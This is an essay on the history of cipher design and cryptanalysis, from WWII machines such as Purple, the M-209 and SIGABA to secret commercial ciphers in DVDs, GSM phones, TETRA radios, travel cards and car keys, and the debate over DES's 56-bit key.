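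The analysts did not solve the twenties until September 1940. The ministry changed the plugboard daily but at first used only 120 starting positions for the switches, so messages from different days often had the same starting position. The analysts converted several of these messages to a common alphabet and compared them. On 20 September, Genevieve Grotjan found the pattern they were looking for. According to the army historian Michael Bigelow, her team leader, Frank Rowlett, gave Friedman the first two complete decrypts a week later. Leo Rosen, an army engineer, had noticed suitable telephone switches in a supply catalogue. The team used such parts to build a working copy of the machine, which no Westerner had ever seen, according to NSA historians.

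Japan learned of the danger within eight months. On 5 May 1941 Tokyo warned its Washington embassy that the United States was almost certainly reading its code messages. The NSA has since released the American decrypt of that telegram. The ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, replied that his staff took "the most stringent precautions" with codes, and asked for details. Two days later the foreign minister, Yōsuke Matsuoka, explained that the warning came from the Germans, who refused to give their reasons. On 20 May Nomura reported that the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, though he did not know which. The Americans translated all four telegrams, which were sent in Purple.

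Cipher Machines, a collectors' website, says the Japanese refused to believe that anyone could break the Purple cipher until after the American congressional hearings that followed the war. The telegrams support a milder criticism. Japan used several codes, the Germans gave no evidence for their warning, and "some of our codes" might have meant the weaker ones. But Nomura's first reply treated the warning as a question about who had access to the codebooks. By 20 May he was more careful and promised to explain by courier or another safe way how he had learned of the American success, but he reported the discovery itself in Purple.

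### Hagelin: a machine its owner expected to lose

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish manufacturer, designed the US Army's M-209, a small mechanical cipher machine. It had six wheels, with 17, 19, 21, 23, 25 and 26 positions, and all moved one step with each letter. Movable pins on the wheels determined how many of the 27 bars on a drum would slide across, and that number, k, set the shift. If A = 0 and Z = 25, the machine turned plaintext letter P into 25 + k − P, subtracting 26 as needed. With k = 5, A becomes E and E becomes A, so the receiver could decrypt with the same settings.

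The wheel sizes of the American M-209 have no common factor, so the wheels returned to their starting point only after 101,405,850 letters. This long cycle gave no protection when a clerk sent two messages on the same setting. An analyst could use the pair to recover a stretch of keystream, then work out the day's arrangement of pins and bars and read the rest of that day's traffic. Crypto Museum says that by early 1943 the Americans assumed the Germans could break a message in under four hours. That speed required messages sent on the same setting, and some solutions took five to seven days.

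The army kept the M-209 because it worked without electricity close to the front. According to the NSA's *Who Came Up With This Idea?*, messages there usually needed protection for 24 to 48 hours at most, since an order to attack at dawn is worthless to the enemy by noon. Unlike the Germans with Enigma, the army put limited trust in its machine and sent more important messages by other means. But many minor messages could together reveal a good deal. German analysts read practice messages that American units sent in England before the Normandy landings, and pieced together a fairly clear picture of the invasion force.

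Hagelin's principle could have supported a stronger machine. The German SG-41 used similar wheels but made them control one another's movements, and the Army Security Agency judged that even recovering the keystream would not have revealed the machine's settings. The Germans ordered 11,000 but built only a small number.

### Crypto AG: weakness for sale

Crypto Museum reports that Hagelin had transferred his patent rights to the US Army for just over $3 million but kept a licence to keep selling his machines. After the war he moved the business to Switzerland, where it became Crypto AG and supplied governments around the world. In 2020 American, German and Swiss journalists used internal intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The company sold secure machines to some customers, but many others received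 machines whose algorithms the owners' codebreakers had weakened.

These buyers made a different mistake from the Germans or the Japanese. They couldn't judge the algorithm themselves and relied on the seller's reputation and Swiss neutrality. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina believed its equipment was compromised, but it kept buying after a company representative blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable.

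### SIGABA: the machine that held

The United States protected its most important messages with SIGABA, which the navy called ECM II. Friedman had broken an American rotor machine in the 1920s by exploiting its regular steps, and he wanted one whose rotors moved unpredictably. Friedman's first solution, described in Mucklow's *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (2015), was a punched paper tape that controlled when each rotor moved. Rowlett, who had the tedious job of making the tapes, proposed using a second set of rotors to control the movement instead. Friedman refused for months to hear him out, because he did not believe that a machine could generate its own random steps. He was also trying to patent the tape, but Mucklow says nobody knows how far that clouded his judgement. Rowlett threatened to go over his head, and in 1935 Friedman finally listened, thought about the idea overnight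 and adopted it.

The finished machine had fifteen rotors, five of which enciphered the text. Each key press also sent four currents through five control rotors and then five smaller index rotors. The wires on which the currents came out determined which cipher rotors moved, and between one and four moved each time. So an attacker couldn't treat most of the machine as fixed while one rotor turned, as Friedman had done in the 1920s.

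Mucklow counts about 2¹⁰⁷ possible settings for SIGABA, but puts finding the rotor arrangement at only 2⁴⁸ trials, far fewer than Enigma's 2⁶⁷ keys. SIGABA was still much harder to attack, because the bombe's shortcut left about a million Enigma settings to test and nobody in the war had a comparable shortcut for SIGABA.

The Americans also worried more about SIGABA's security than the Germans did about Enigma's. A separate machine generated the daily keys, so clerks couldn't fall into predictable habits when choosing them. Armed guards watched over SIGABAs overseas, and the Americans did not show the design even to the British. The M-209 carried much of the routine traffic, which left an attacker fewer SIGABA messages to study. When the Americans suspected, wrongly, late in the war that an enemy had got hold of a SIGABA, Eisenhower ordered about 150,000 new rotors for all 10,060 machines.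 The German army kept the same Enigma rotor wiring throughout the war because it believed a captured rotor did no harm.

In early 1944, German analysts began studying what were almost certainly SIGABA messages. They gave up that September, recording the work as "unprofitable". Captured codebreakers who boasted of other successes had nothing to say about SIGABA. An NSA exhibit page, *SIGABA/ECM* (2021), calls it the only machine system of the war to remain completely unbroken, although Mucklow reports that the Germans made no headway against Britain's Typex either.

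This record is good evidence, but the Germans made no effort comparable to Bletchley's. Hüttenhain said they did not try hard to break Typex because it resembled Enigma, which they wrongly believed nobody could solve. The Americans did not treat SIGABA's survival as proof that it was secure. According to NSA historians, they began work on replacements after the war in case its secrets leaked or its accumulated traffic allowed someone to break it.

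### Design, operation and refusal of evidence

| | Design | Operation | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Psi wheels moved together; chi wheels moved regularly | A long message sent twice on one setting | Repairs to the wrong wheels |
| Purple | Alphabet split into six and twenty | Few starting positions; predictable openings | A vague warning, and no change of machine |
| M-209 | Keystream revealed the day's settings | Repeated settings; captured key lists | Known risk, limited to short-lived messages |
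| Crypto AG | Deliberately weak algorithms | No error needed | Customers accepted the seller's assurances |

In the three wartime cases, attackers exploited operators' mistakes, and the machine's design determined how much traffic each mistake exposed. A repeated setting on the M-209 could expose a whole day's traffic, while on the SG-41 it would have exposed only the messages involved. The design could also make mistakes more likely. Tutte supposed that the Lorenz machine had a switch that returned every wheel to its starting position, which would have made it hard for a tired operator not to reuse a setting now and then.

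Refusing to accept evidence could make these breaks last longer, though it did not cause any of them. When Allied investigators reached Tokyo in 1945, they had orders to stay away from the Foreign Ministry. TICOM, the Allied programme that investigated enemy codebreaking, feared that questions would reveal what the Allies knew about a cipher system Japanese diplomats abroad were still using. The interviews had to wait until November.

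## Did keeping a cipher's design secret protect phones, DVDs, cards and car keys?

The US military could keep SIGABA's design secret because it owned and guarded every machine. From the 1980s, manufacturers built ciphers into phones, DVDs, travel cards and car keys, which they sold to the public by the million. Many still tried to keep the designs secret by showing them only to licensed firms that signed confidentiality agreements. Most of these systems failed Kerckhoffs's test, because they did not stay secure once their designs got out.

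### DVD scrambling

The DVD went on sale in 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which was meant to stop people from copying films. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how it worked. Each disc had its own disc key, which unlocked a title key, which unlocked the film. The disc carried 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A licensed player held a few player keys and used one to decrypt the matching copy. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave its copy off future discs, and the compromised player would be unable to play them.

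This plan relied on every manufacturer hiding its player keys. In 1999 a small group of programmers found a poorly protected key in a software player from Xing Technology. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* traces their motive to the lack of a DVD player for the Linux operating system. The body that licensed CSS would not deal with Linux developers because they usually published their code. In late October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs.

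The studios could have dropped Xing's key from new discs, but within weeks Stevenson showed that this would achieve nothing. CSS makes its keystream from two shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at a time while a fixed rule computes a new bit to fill the gap. In a 40-bit CSS key, 16 bits set the first register and 24 set the second. The cipher adds the two registers' outputs byte by byte.

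An attacker who knows six bytes of keystream can deal with the registers one at a time:

1. He guesses the 16 key bits of the first register and runs it for three bytes.
2. He subtracts those three bytes from the keystream. If his guess was right, the remainder is the output of the second register, and it reveals that register's entire state.
3. He runs both registers for three more bytes and compares the result with the keystream.

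The attack takes at most 65,536 (2¹⁶) guesses, whereas trying every key would take 2⁴⁰. CSS scrambled its encrypted keys a little further, but Stevenson could undo that step by trying 256 values for one byte. Anyone with one working player key could therefore decrypt a disc's key, compare it with the other 408 encrypted copies, and work out the other player keys.

Stevenson also found a way to open a disc without any player key. Each disc carried the disc key encrypted under itself so that players could check that they had decrypted it correctly. To attack this value, he guessed the first register (2¹⁶ possibilities), one intermediate byte (2⁸) and one of two options for the second register, for a total of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. A 450 MHz Pentium III finished in under 18 seconds.

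The designers had chosen 40-bit keys to comply with American export rules, which limited key lengths so that a government could try every key. Stevenson learned that other people had already found disc keys by brute force. But the cipher was also 2¹⁵ times weaker than its key length suggested, which was the designers' own mistake and not a requirement of the export rules. Outside reviewers would probably have noticed this mistake, since Stevenson published his analysis within weeks of the code appearing.

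Film studios then sued the hacker magazine *2600* under a 1998 American law that bans tools for bypassing copy protection. In 2000 a judge ordered the magazine to remove DeCSS and its links to other copies, and an appeal court upheld the order the next year. The licensing body had less success in California, where it argued that CSS was a trade secret. Its own lawyers accidentally put the algorithm in the public court file. In 2004 an appeal court lifted an injunction against one person who had posted DeCSS, because the licensing body had not shown that CSS was still a secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. The studios could now use the law against particular publishers, but anyone who wanted DeCSS could still find it.

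### GSM phones

GSM, the European standard for second-generation (2G) mobile phones, came into service in 1991. It encrypts a call between the phone and the nearest base station. Its two original ciphers were A5/1 and a weaker version for export, A5/2. By 2000, about 130 million customers relied on A5/1 and another 100 million on A5/2 (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*, 2000).

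A5/1 has three shift registers of 19, 22 and 23 bits. At each step the cipher compares one bit near the middle of each register and moves only the registers whose bit matches the majority. If the three bits are 0, 1 and 1, only the second and third registers move. Each register moves three times out of four on average, so none has the regular motion that exposed the chi wheels of the Lorenz machine. The keystream is the XOR of the bits at the ends of the registers. Phones send speech in short frames, one every 4.6 milliseconds. For each frame the cipher starts again from the 64-bit session key and a public frame number, which serves as the nonce.

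The approximate design leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the exact design of both ciphers from an ordinary phone, and the GSM organisation confirmed that he was right. He also found that every version in use set ten of the 64 key bits to zero, which reduced a full search from 2⁶⁴ keys to 2⁵⁴, or by a factor of 1,024.

Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner exploited the size of the registers, and their attack did not need the ten zeros. The registers together hold only 64 bits, so they have no more possible states than there are keys. An attacker can build a table of many states in advance and store it on disk, with the output each state produces. When he later intercepts a call and knows some of its keystream, he looks up pieces of that keystream in the table. If the table contains *a* states and the call passes through *b* states, a match becomes likely when *a* × *b* reaches about 2⁶⁴.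 In 2000 a PC's disks could hold about 2³⁵ states, and a two-minute call supplied about 2²². The product was 2⁵⁷, which is 128 times too small for a likely match.

They closed the gap by using two more flaws. The bits that control movement are so far from the output bits that for about 16 steps neither group affects the other, so an attacker can directly construct the states whose output begins with a chosen 16-bit pattern and ignore the rest. The second flaw was the frequent restarts. A state found anywhere in a frame is only a few steps from the frame's starting state, which reveals the key. After a one-time preparation of up to 2⁴⁸ steps, one PC could find a key in a second from two minutes of conversation, or in a few minutes from two seconds of it.

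This was not yet a practical break. The researchers had tested only samples of the preparation, and they assumed that the attacker already knew some keystream, which means knowing what was said. They made no claims about real networks.

*Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2003) showed how to attack GSM encryption without known plaintext. GSM adds error-correcting bits to a message before encrypting it, although the reverse order would be safer. On one control channel, this expands a 184-bit message to 456 bits, so 272 independent relationships hold among those bits whatever the message is. Because GSM encrypts with XOR, each relationship gives the attacker an equation whose only unknowns are keystream bits.

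These equations are easy to solve for A5/2. The cipher's fourth register alone controls when the other three move, and this register has only 2¹⁶ possible starting states. Once the attacker guesses that state, every keystream bit becomes a sum of unknown bits and products of two unknown bits. The attacker treats each product as a separate unknown, which gives 655 unknowns, and solves the system by ordinary elimination. After about five and a half hours of preparation, the researchers' PC could find a key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of radio signal.

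A downgrade attack also endangered customers with the stronger cipher, A5/1. GSM checked the identity of phones but not of networks, so an attacker could pose as a base station. The phone used the same session key for whichever cipher the network requested, so the attacker could ask for A5/2, find the key and use it to decrypt the A5/1 call. The standard gave a phone 12 seconds to answer the network, and the attack took less than a second. An attacker could also record an A5/1 call and decrypt it years later. The network had sent the random number used to create the session key unencrypted, so the attacker could send it to the phone again and make the phone recreate the old key.

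Barkan and colleagues pointed out that the same attack would work even against A5/3, a newer, stronger cipher based on a published design, because the protocol let an attacker make a phone use the weak A5/2 instead. The industry eventually barred A5/2 from new phones.

A5/1 on its own lasted longer. By 2008 researchers with a special-purpose machine could recover its internal state from 64 bits of keystream in about six hours on average. In December 2009 the German researcher Karsten Nohl and a group of volunteers publicly released about two terabytes of tables that they had computed on their graphics cards. A spokeswoman for the GSM Association called eavesdropping this way theoretically possible but practically unlikely. The next year Frank Stevenson, who had analysed CSS, released a program that used the tables to find keys. By then A5/1 had been in service for 19 years, and its exact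 design had been public for 11.

### Ciphers weakened on purpose

A5/2 was widely known to be the export version, and therefore to be weak. Export controls also affected web encryption and influenced at least two other secret European ciphers whose users were not told how weak the encryption was.

When GSM networks began to carry internet data in the late 1990s, they needed a new cipher. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gave the job to its expert group, SAGE. In 1998 six organisations spent 429 working days designing and evaluating GEA-1, which had a 64-bit key. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, quote the brief for a "generally exportable" cipher. Nohl and Luca Melette had reverse-engineered GEA-1 by 2011 and broke it on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. Beierle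 and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source and published it.

GEA-1 has three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third together hold 64 bits, but the way GEA-1 loads its key limits them to 2⁴⁰ starting states, rather than nearly 2⁶⁴. An attacker can store the outputs of the second register in a table of 44.5 gigabytes, run through the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two, and look for a combination that matches 65 known bits of keystream.

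To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers replaced the two registers with random ones a million times and never came close to so large a loss. They also found a French decree of 1998 that relaxed the rules on using and importing ciphers whose keys could be found in 2⁴⁰ trials. The evidence that the weakness was deliberate is strong, and Knight reported in *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* that the organisation behind the cipher had admitted it. ETSI had banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but in 2021 the researchers still had to ask manufacturers to remove it, according to *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, a notice from CASA, the German research cluster that helped fund the study.

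The successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no sign that it had been deliberately weakened, but they still broke it with about 2⁴⁵ operations. The attacker must know all 1,600 bytes of keystream in a frame, which makes the attack much harder to use.

TETRA is a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995. Police forces in many countries use it, as do armies, railways, pipeline operators and power companies. It had four secret ciphers. TEA1 was for general use anywhere, TEA2 for European emergency services, TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere, and TEA4 for commercial users, who hardly adopted it. To get the specifications, manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering.

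*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted three of the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. A programming error in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on the main processor, and from there they took over a second processor that handled signals. The ciphers were in a module that Motorola had encrypted with AES. To get the key, the researchers repeatedly cleared parts of the chip's fast memory and timed the decryption. Small delays revealed which table entries this implementation of AES had looked up, which let them recover the key without breaking the algorithm itself.

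They saw at once that TEA1 was weak. It compresses its 80-bit key into a 32-bit register before producing any keystream, so 2⁴⁸ keys produce the same register value. One graphics card searched all 2³² possible values in about 52 seconds. Researchers in Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and noticed the same flaw, but had not planned to publish it.

Another serious flaw affected all the TETRA ciphers, and anyone could have found it by reading the public part of the standard. The nonce comes from the network's clock, and radios accept the time from unauthenticated broadcasts. An attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back, which makes it reuse an old keystream. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged researchers from studying the rest of the system.

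Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, defended TEA1 in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said export controls would not have allowed a cipher with 80 bits of real strength, and that his committee's predecessors learned of the reduction to 32 bits only when SAGE delivered the algorithm. He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough to withstand brute force 25 years earlier.

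That last claim is hard to accept. In 2000, Biryukov and colleagues assumed that a standard PC could test ten million guesses a second in one attack on A5/1. At that speed, testing 2³² keys takes about seven minutes, and a search a hundred times slower would take about 12 hours. Crypto Museum reports that the Midnight Blue team made the same point by running its cracking program on a laptop from 1998.

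His claim about exports is more credible. Crypto Museum says a company called Philips Crypto developed TEA1 for ETSI in 1996 and 1997, and that one of the developers remembers the 32-bit limit as a condition of export approval that anyone could see in the code, though very few people had access to the code. Alich, Askeland and colleagues observe in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a plain 32-bit key would have met the same rules without hiding anything. Whether TEA1 contained a "backdoor" depends partly on how the word is defined. ETSI's customers believed they were buying 80-bit encryption, and Murgatroyd admitted to Zetter that a private algorithm made that difficult for them to judge.

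When the findings came out in July 2023, ETSI (2023) said it knew of no attacks on working networks and advised that end-to-end encryption, an optional extra layer, would make up for TEA1's weakness. According to the team's talk description for the hacker camp WHY2025 (2025), this kind of advice led them to examine that layer next. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists what they found. One version of the layer, in a popular Sepura radio, used AES with its 128-bit key deliberately reduced to 56 bits. ETSI's repair for the clock attack did not work. Networks that ran TEA1 alongside TEA3 repeated GSM's mistake with A5/2 by using the same network key for both, so an attacker could find the key through TEA1 and read the TEA3 traffic.

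TEA3 itself is so far unbroken. Alich and colleagues studied it after the specification became public and found that its 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. This would allow an attack on about three-quarters of all keys if the nonce were at least 32 bits long, but it is only 29. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2 either. A secret cipher can be reasonably strong, but nobody outside ETSI's circle could have known which of the TETRA ciphers were.

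### Travel cards

Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic, a cheap contactless card, in 1994. Philips's chip business later became NXP, which sold the card for use in office doors, London's Oyster card and the Dutch travel card, the OV-chipkaart. The card and reader proved their identities to each other using CRYPTO1, a secret stream cipher with a 48-bit key. Trying all 2⁴⁸ keys takes just over three days at a billion trials a second, so even a flawless CRYPTO1 would not have resisted a determined attacker for long.

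Nohl and two German colleagues, Henryk Plötz and a hacker known as Starbug, worked out the cipher by examining the chip. They dissolved the plastic card, polished the chip down layer by layer and photographed each layer through a microscope. Such chips contain thousands of logic gates but only a few dozen types, so software could recognise the gates in the photographs. The team then traced the wires between them. They presented their first results in December 2007. They had also found that the card's random numbers were only 16 bits long and depended on how long the card had been switched on, so an attacker who controlled the timing could make the card repeat the same number.

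A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen completed the description and found a worse flaw. CRYPTO1 computes its output from 20 bits of a 48-bit register, all in alternate positions. An attacker can therefore work on the odd and even positions separately, as two problems of 24 bits each. After one or two login attempts at a genuine reader, the group could recover a key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. In 2009 the group showed that an attacker could get a key in about the same time from the card alone.

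The university warned the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to publish that October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication, arguing that it would help criminals. The judge refused in July, giving weight to the researchers' freedom of expression and holding that any damage to the company would come from its sale of a flawed chip. The paper appeared on schedule, which gave owners of the system seven months to prepare. They could not replace all the cards in that time, but they could add guards and central checks for cloned cards.

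### Car keys

Since the 1990s most car keys have contained a small radio chip. When the driver turns the key, the car sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and the engine starts only if the chip returns the right response. The chip computes the response with a secret key that it shares with the car.

Texas Instruments' version, DST40, had a 40-bit key and was used in millions of Fords and in tags used to pay for petrol at Exxon and Mobil stations. A team from Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories broke it in 2005. The company had published a rough diagram of the cipher, and the team worked out the missing parts by sending carefully chosen challenges to chips and studying the responses. Each response has only 24 bits, so one response leaves 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2²⁴ = 65,536 possible keys, and a second usually identifies the right one. The team found five keys in under two hours, using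 16 programmable chips in parallel. They then bought petrol and started a car with a device that imitated the original chips.

Thirteen years later, researchers at KU Leuven found that Tesla's supplier had used DST40 in the Model S key fob, even though the secret cipher had already been publicly broken. They computed the response of all 2⁴⁰ keys to one fixed challenge and sorted the keys by response, producing a table of about 5.4 terabytes. After exchanging a few messages with a fob, they could use the table to clone it within seconds.

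KeeLoq, a cipher used in many remote door locks, dates from the 1980s and belonged to the American company Microchip. It has a 64-bit key and scrambles 32 bits of data in 528 rounds. Confidential documents describing it appeared on a Russian website in 2006, and cryptographers soon noticed that it repeatedly uses its 64 key bits in the same order. An attack published in 2008 exploited this repetition and required 65 minutes with the victim's remote control and about a week of computing on 64 processor cores.

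That attack was probably too much trouble for a thief, but another group in Bochum found a much easier one that year. They measured changes in a receiver's power consumption as it decrypted messages and used them to recover the manufacturer's master key. Manufacturers commonly derived every remote's key from the master key, so anyone who had it could clone a remote after intercepting two of its messages from a distance. Every customer's security had depended on a secret stored in equipment that an attacker could buy, as with the player keys in CSS.

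Megamos Crypto had a 96-bit key, the longest of the three, and protected cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham obtained the algorithm from Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian program for making spare car keys that had been on sale since 2009. They found three attacks:

- The cipher keeps only 56 bits of internal state. After overhearing the car and key twice, an attacker could find the full key with the work of about 2⁴⁹ encryptions.
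- In many cars the chip let anyone overwrite its key in 16-bit pieces. An attacker could change one piece at a time until the chip's responses matched the old ones. This took at most about 3 × 2¹⁶ attempts, or half an hour in practice.
- Some manufacturers had chosen keys with so little randomness that a laptop could find them in minutes.

The researchers were due to present their paper in August 2013. That June, Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London. The judge accepted that the work was serious research. But he thought the team must have realised that the Tango program's copy of the algorithm might have a dubious origin, and he believed publication would help car thieves. Volkswagen was willing to let the researchers publish without the algorithm, but they declined because other scientists could not have checked the results. The two sides eventually settled, and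 the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

The judge was right that the paper explained how to attack the algorithm, which a thief could not learn from the algorithm alone. But the program remained on sale throughout those two years, so a well-funded criminal could have repeated the analysis. Meanwhile, the cars' owners did not know the details of the risk. The delay would have been more useful if Volkswagen could have used it to repair the cars, but a full repair meant replacing hardware in both the key and the vehicle.

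### What secrecy bought

Murgatroyd ended his interview with Zetter by saying that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security". The dates give this view some support:

| Cipher | Designed or first used | Full design public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 1996 | 1999 | 3 |
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1999 | 8 |
| CRYPTO1 (MIFARE Classic) | 1994 | 2008 | 14 |
| KeeLoq | mid-1980s | 2006 | about 20 |
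| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | 23 |
| TEA1 | 1996–97 | 2023 | about 26 |

Secrecy that lasts 14 or 20 years is long for a commercial product. CSS lost its secrecy fastest, probably because thousands of programmers wanted to play DVDs and could examine a software player without special equipment, while few hobbyists owned a police radio. The table may understate how long secrecy lasts, since it leaves out any cipher whose design is still unknown.

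But these are the years before the public knew, and an attacker may have known much sooner. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a set of slides on the TETRA work, points out that many manufacturers in different countries had the specifications, and that several had since merged or changed hands. The most capable adversaries had probably obtained copies through local manufacturers or theft. ETSI's statement that it knew of no attacks is weak evidence that there were none, because someone who only listens leaves no trace. Murgatroyd conceded to Zetter that an intelligence agency would not announce what it was reading.

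A better argument for these designers is that several of them never promised strong protection, and weak protection can be worth buying if the buyer knows it is weak. GEA-1's evaluators judged it adequate against eavesdropping "within this operational context", and Stevenson doubted whether CSS had ever been a serious cipher. Anyone with a radio scanner could listen to calls on earlier analogue phones. A5/1 prevented such casual listening for most of two decades, though it could not have kept out a government.

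Secrecy did most harm by keeping buyers from knowing how strong a cipher was. A power company that knew TEA1 had 32 bits of strength could have added its own encryption, as Murgatroyd said British users did on top of TEA2. Because the design was secret, the company could learn TEA1's actual strength only from a manufacturer that was trying to sell it radios.

Murgatroyd also said, correctly, that public algorithms grow weak with age. When he spoke to Zetter, he expected three new TETRA ciphers to stay secret, on the "strong recommendation" of governments. That October his committee agreed unanimously to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new, and ETSI (2023) invited academics to review them. Its spokesperson said in Land Mobile's *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms* that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public algorithms such as AES now protected governments and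 critical infrastructure. The specifications, published in 2024, showed that one of the new ciphers, TEA7, takes a 192-bit key but provides 56 bits of security.

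## Can a sound cipher fail only because its key is too short?

TEA7's 56 bits of security match the key length of a much older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The DES algorithm was public, and nobody has published an attack on it that is easier to carry out than trying every key. Critics correctly warned from the start that DES had too few keys, though many also suspected a secret weakness that did not exist.

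### The NSA and the 56-bit key

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, wanted a cipher for unclassified government data. After two public appeals, it got one from IBM, whose earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key. NBS published IBM's algorithm in March 1975, invited comments and held two workshops the next year, according to NIST's short history *Data Encryption Standard*. NSA staff also took part in the work.

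In 1978 a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Thomas Johnson wrote in an internal NSA history, since declassified, that the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force. He wrote that it also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56.

### The $20 million machine

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the Stanford researchers who had introduced public-key cryptography, had objected to the short key since 1975. In June 1977 they published a design for a machine to search for it. A million chips would each test one key every microsecond, for a total of 10¹² keys a second. There are 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, so a full search would take 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, and an average search 10 hours. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, half for the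 chips at $10 each and half for power supplies and control circuits. Over five years of use, that was about $5,000 for each key found. They also expected computing costs to fall tenfold every five years.

In August 1976 NBS held a workshop on designing a large machine to recover DES keys. The participants expected such a machine to cost tens of millions of dollars and doubted that anyone could have one working before 1990. NBS also pointed out that it would review the standard every five years.

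Estimates of what it would take to find a DES key kept falling. A design from the mid-1980s would have needed at most four weeks and $1 million. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian engineer, designed a $1 million machine in detail, down to its 57,600 chips. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) estimated that it would find a key in three and a half hours on average. NIST still renewed the standard at the end of 1993.

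By January 1997, nobody had publicly found a DES key. That month the company RSA Data Security offered $10,000 to anyone who could decrypt a DES message. Rocke Verser, a programmer in Colorado, recruited volunteers over the internet to run his search program in their computers' spare time. In June they found the key after covering about a quarter of the possibilities. A year later Robert Litt, a senior official at the US Justice Department, still cited the effort, which took 14,000 computers four months, to show how hard it was to decrypt a single message.

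In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, won a later contest from the same company in 56 hours with one machine. *DES Key Search Project*, the builders' web page, records that EFF built the machine with two companies, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies. The machine used 1,856 custom chips and cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so a full search would have taken a little over nine days, and the builders were somewhat lucky to finish so soon.

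| | Price | Keys per second | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | $20 million | 1 trillion | 10 hours |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 2.9 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| Volunteers, 1997 | Spare time | 7 billion at peak | 60 days |
| EFF machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 90 billion | 4.6 days |

The officials had some reason to doubt the $20 million figure. The EFF machine tested only about seven times as many keys per dollar as Diffie and Hellman had claimed for 1977, before allowing for inflation. Their own forecast of falling costs implied an improvement of about 16,000 times. The EFF paid the design costs of a single machine, but that can't explain such a large gap, so the 1977 price was probably much too low.

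That error hardly mattered, because an intelligence agency could have afforded the machine even at $200 million, and its price would have kept falling while the key stayed the same length. The EFF machine would have taken 26 minutes on average to find a 48-bit key, the length the NSA wanted. It would have taken about three years to find a 64-bit key and about 6 × 10¹⁹ years to find Lucifer's 128-bit key.

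### The altered tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the key with the data by XOR, then passes the result through eight tables (S-boxes), each of which replaces six bits with four. The cipher's strength depends on these tables because the rest of it only rearranges and XORs bits, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra.

IBM's original tables differed from the final ones. Alan Konheim, who worked on the project, recalled that IBM had sent the originals to Washington and got back a different set. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, insisted that the NSA had dictated nothing. Neither organisation would explain how the final tables were chosen, so critics suspected a hidden shortcut for breaking the cipher.

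In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses many pairs of plaintexts that differ in the same bits and has them encrypted. XORing both members of a pair with the same key leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker knows the difference that enters a substitution table without knowing the key. In a badly chosen table, that difference often produces one particular difference at the output. The attacker can follow such a pattern through most of the rounds, then guess key bits for the last round and keep the guess that fits the most pairs.

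Against DES this works poorly. The best repeating pattern has a 1 in 234 chance of surviving two rounds, and it must do so six times in a row for the full attack to work. Since 234⁶ is about 2⁴⁷, the attacker needs roughly 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, or more than a million gigabytes. Biham and Shamir calculated that about 2²¹ would be enough with random tables, and that just reordering the eight tables could reduce the number to 2³⁸.

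Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the coincidence in 1994. His team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The team kept quiet because the NSA feared that an explanation would reveal a powerful technique that also worked on other ciphers. Coppersmith credited IBM with the stronger tables, while Johnson's history gives the NSA some of the credit, but in both accounts the change protected users.

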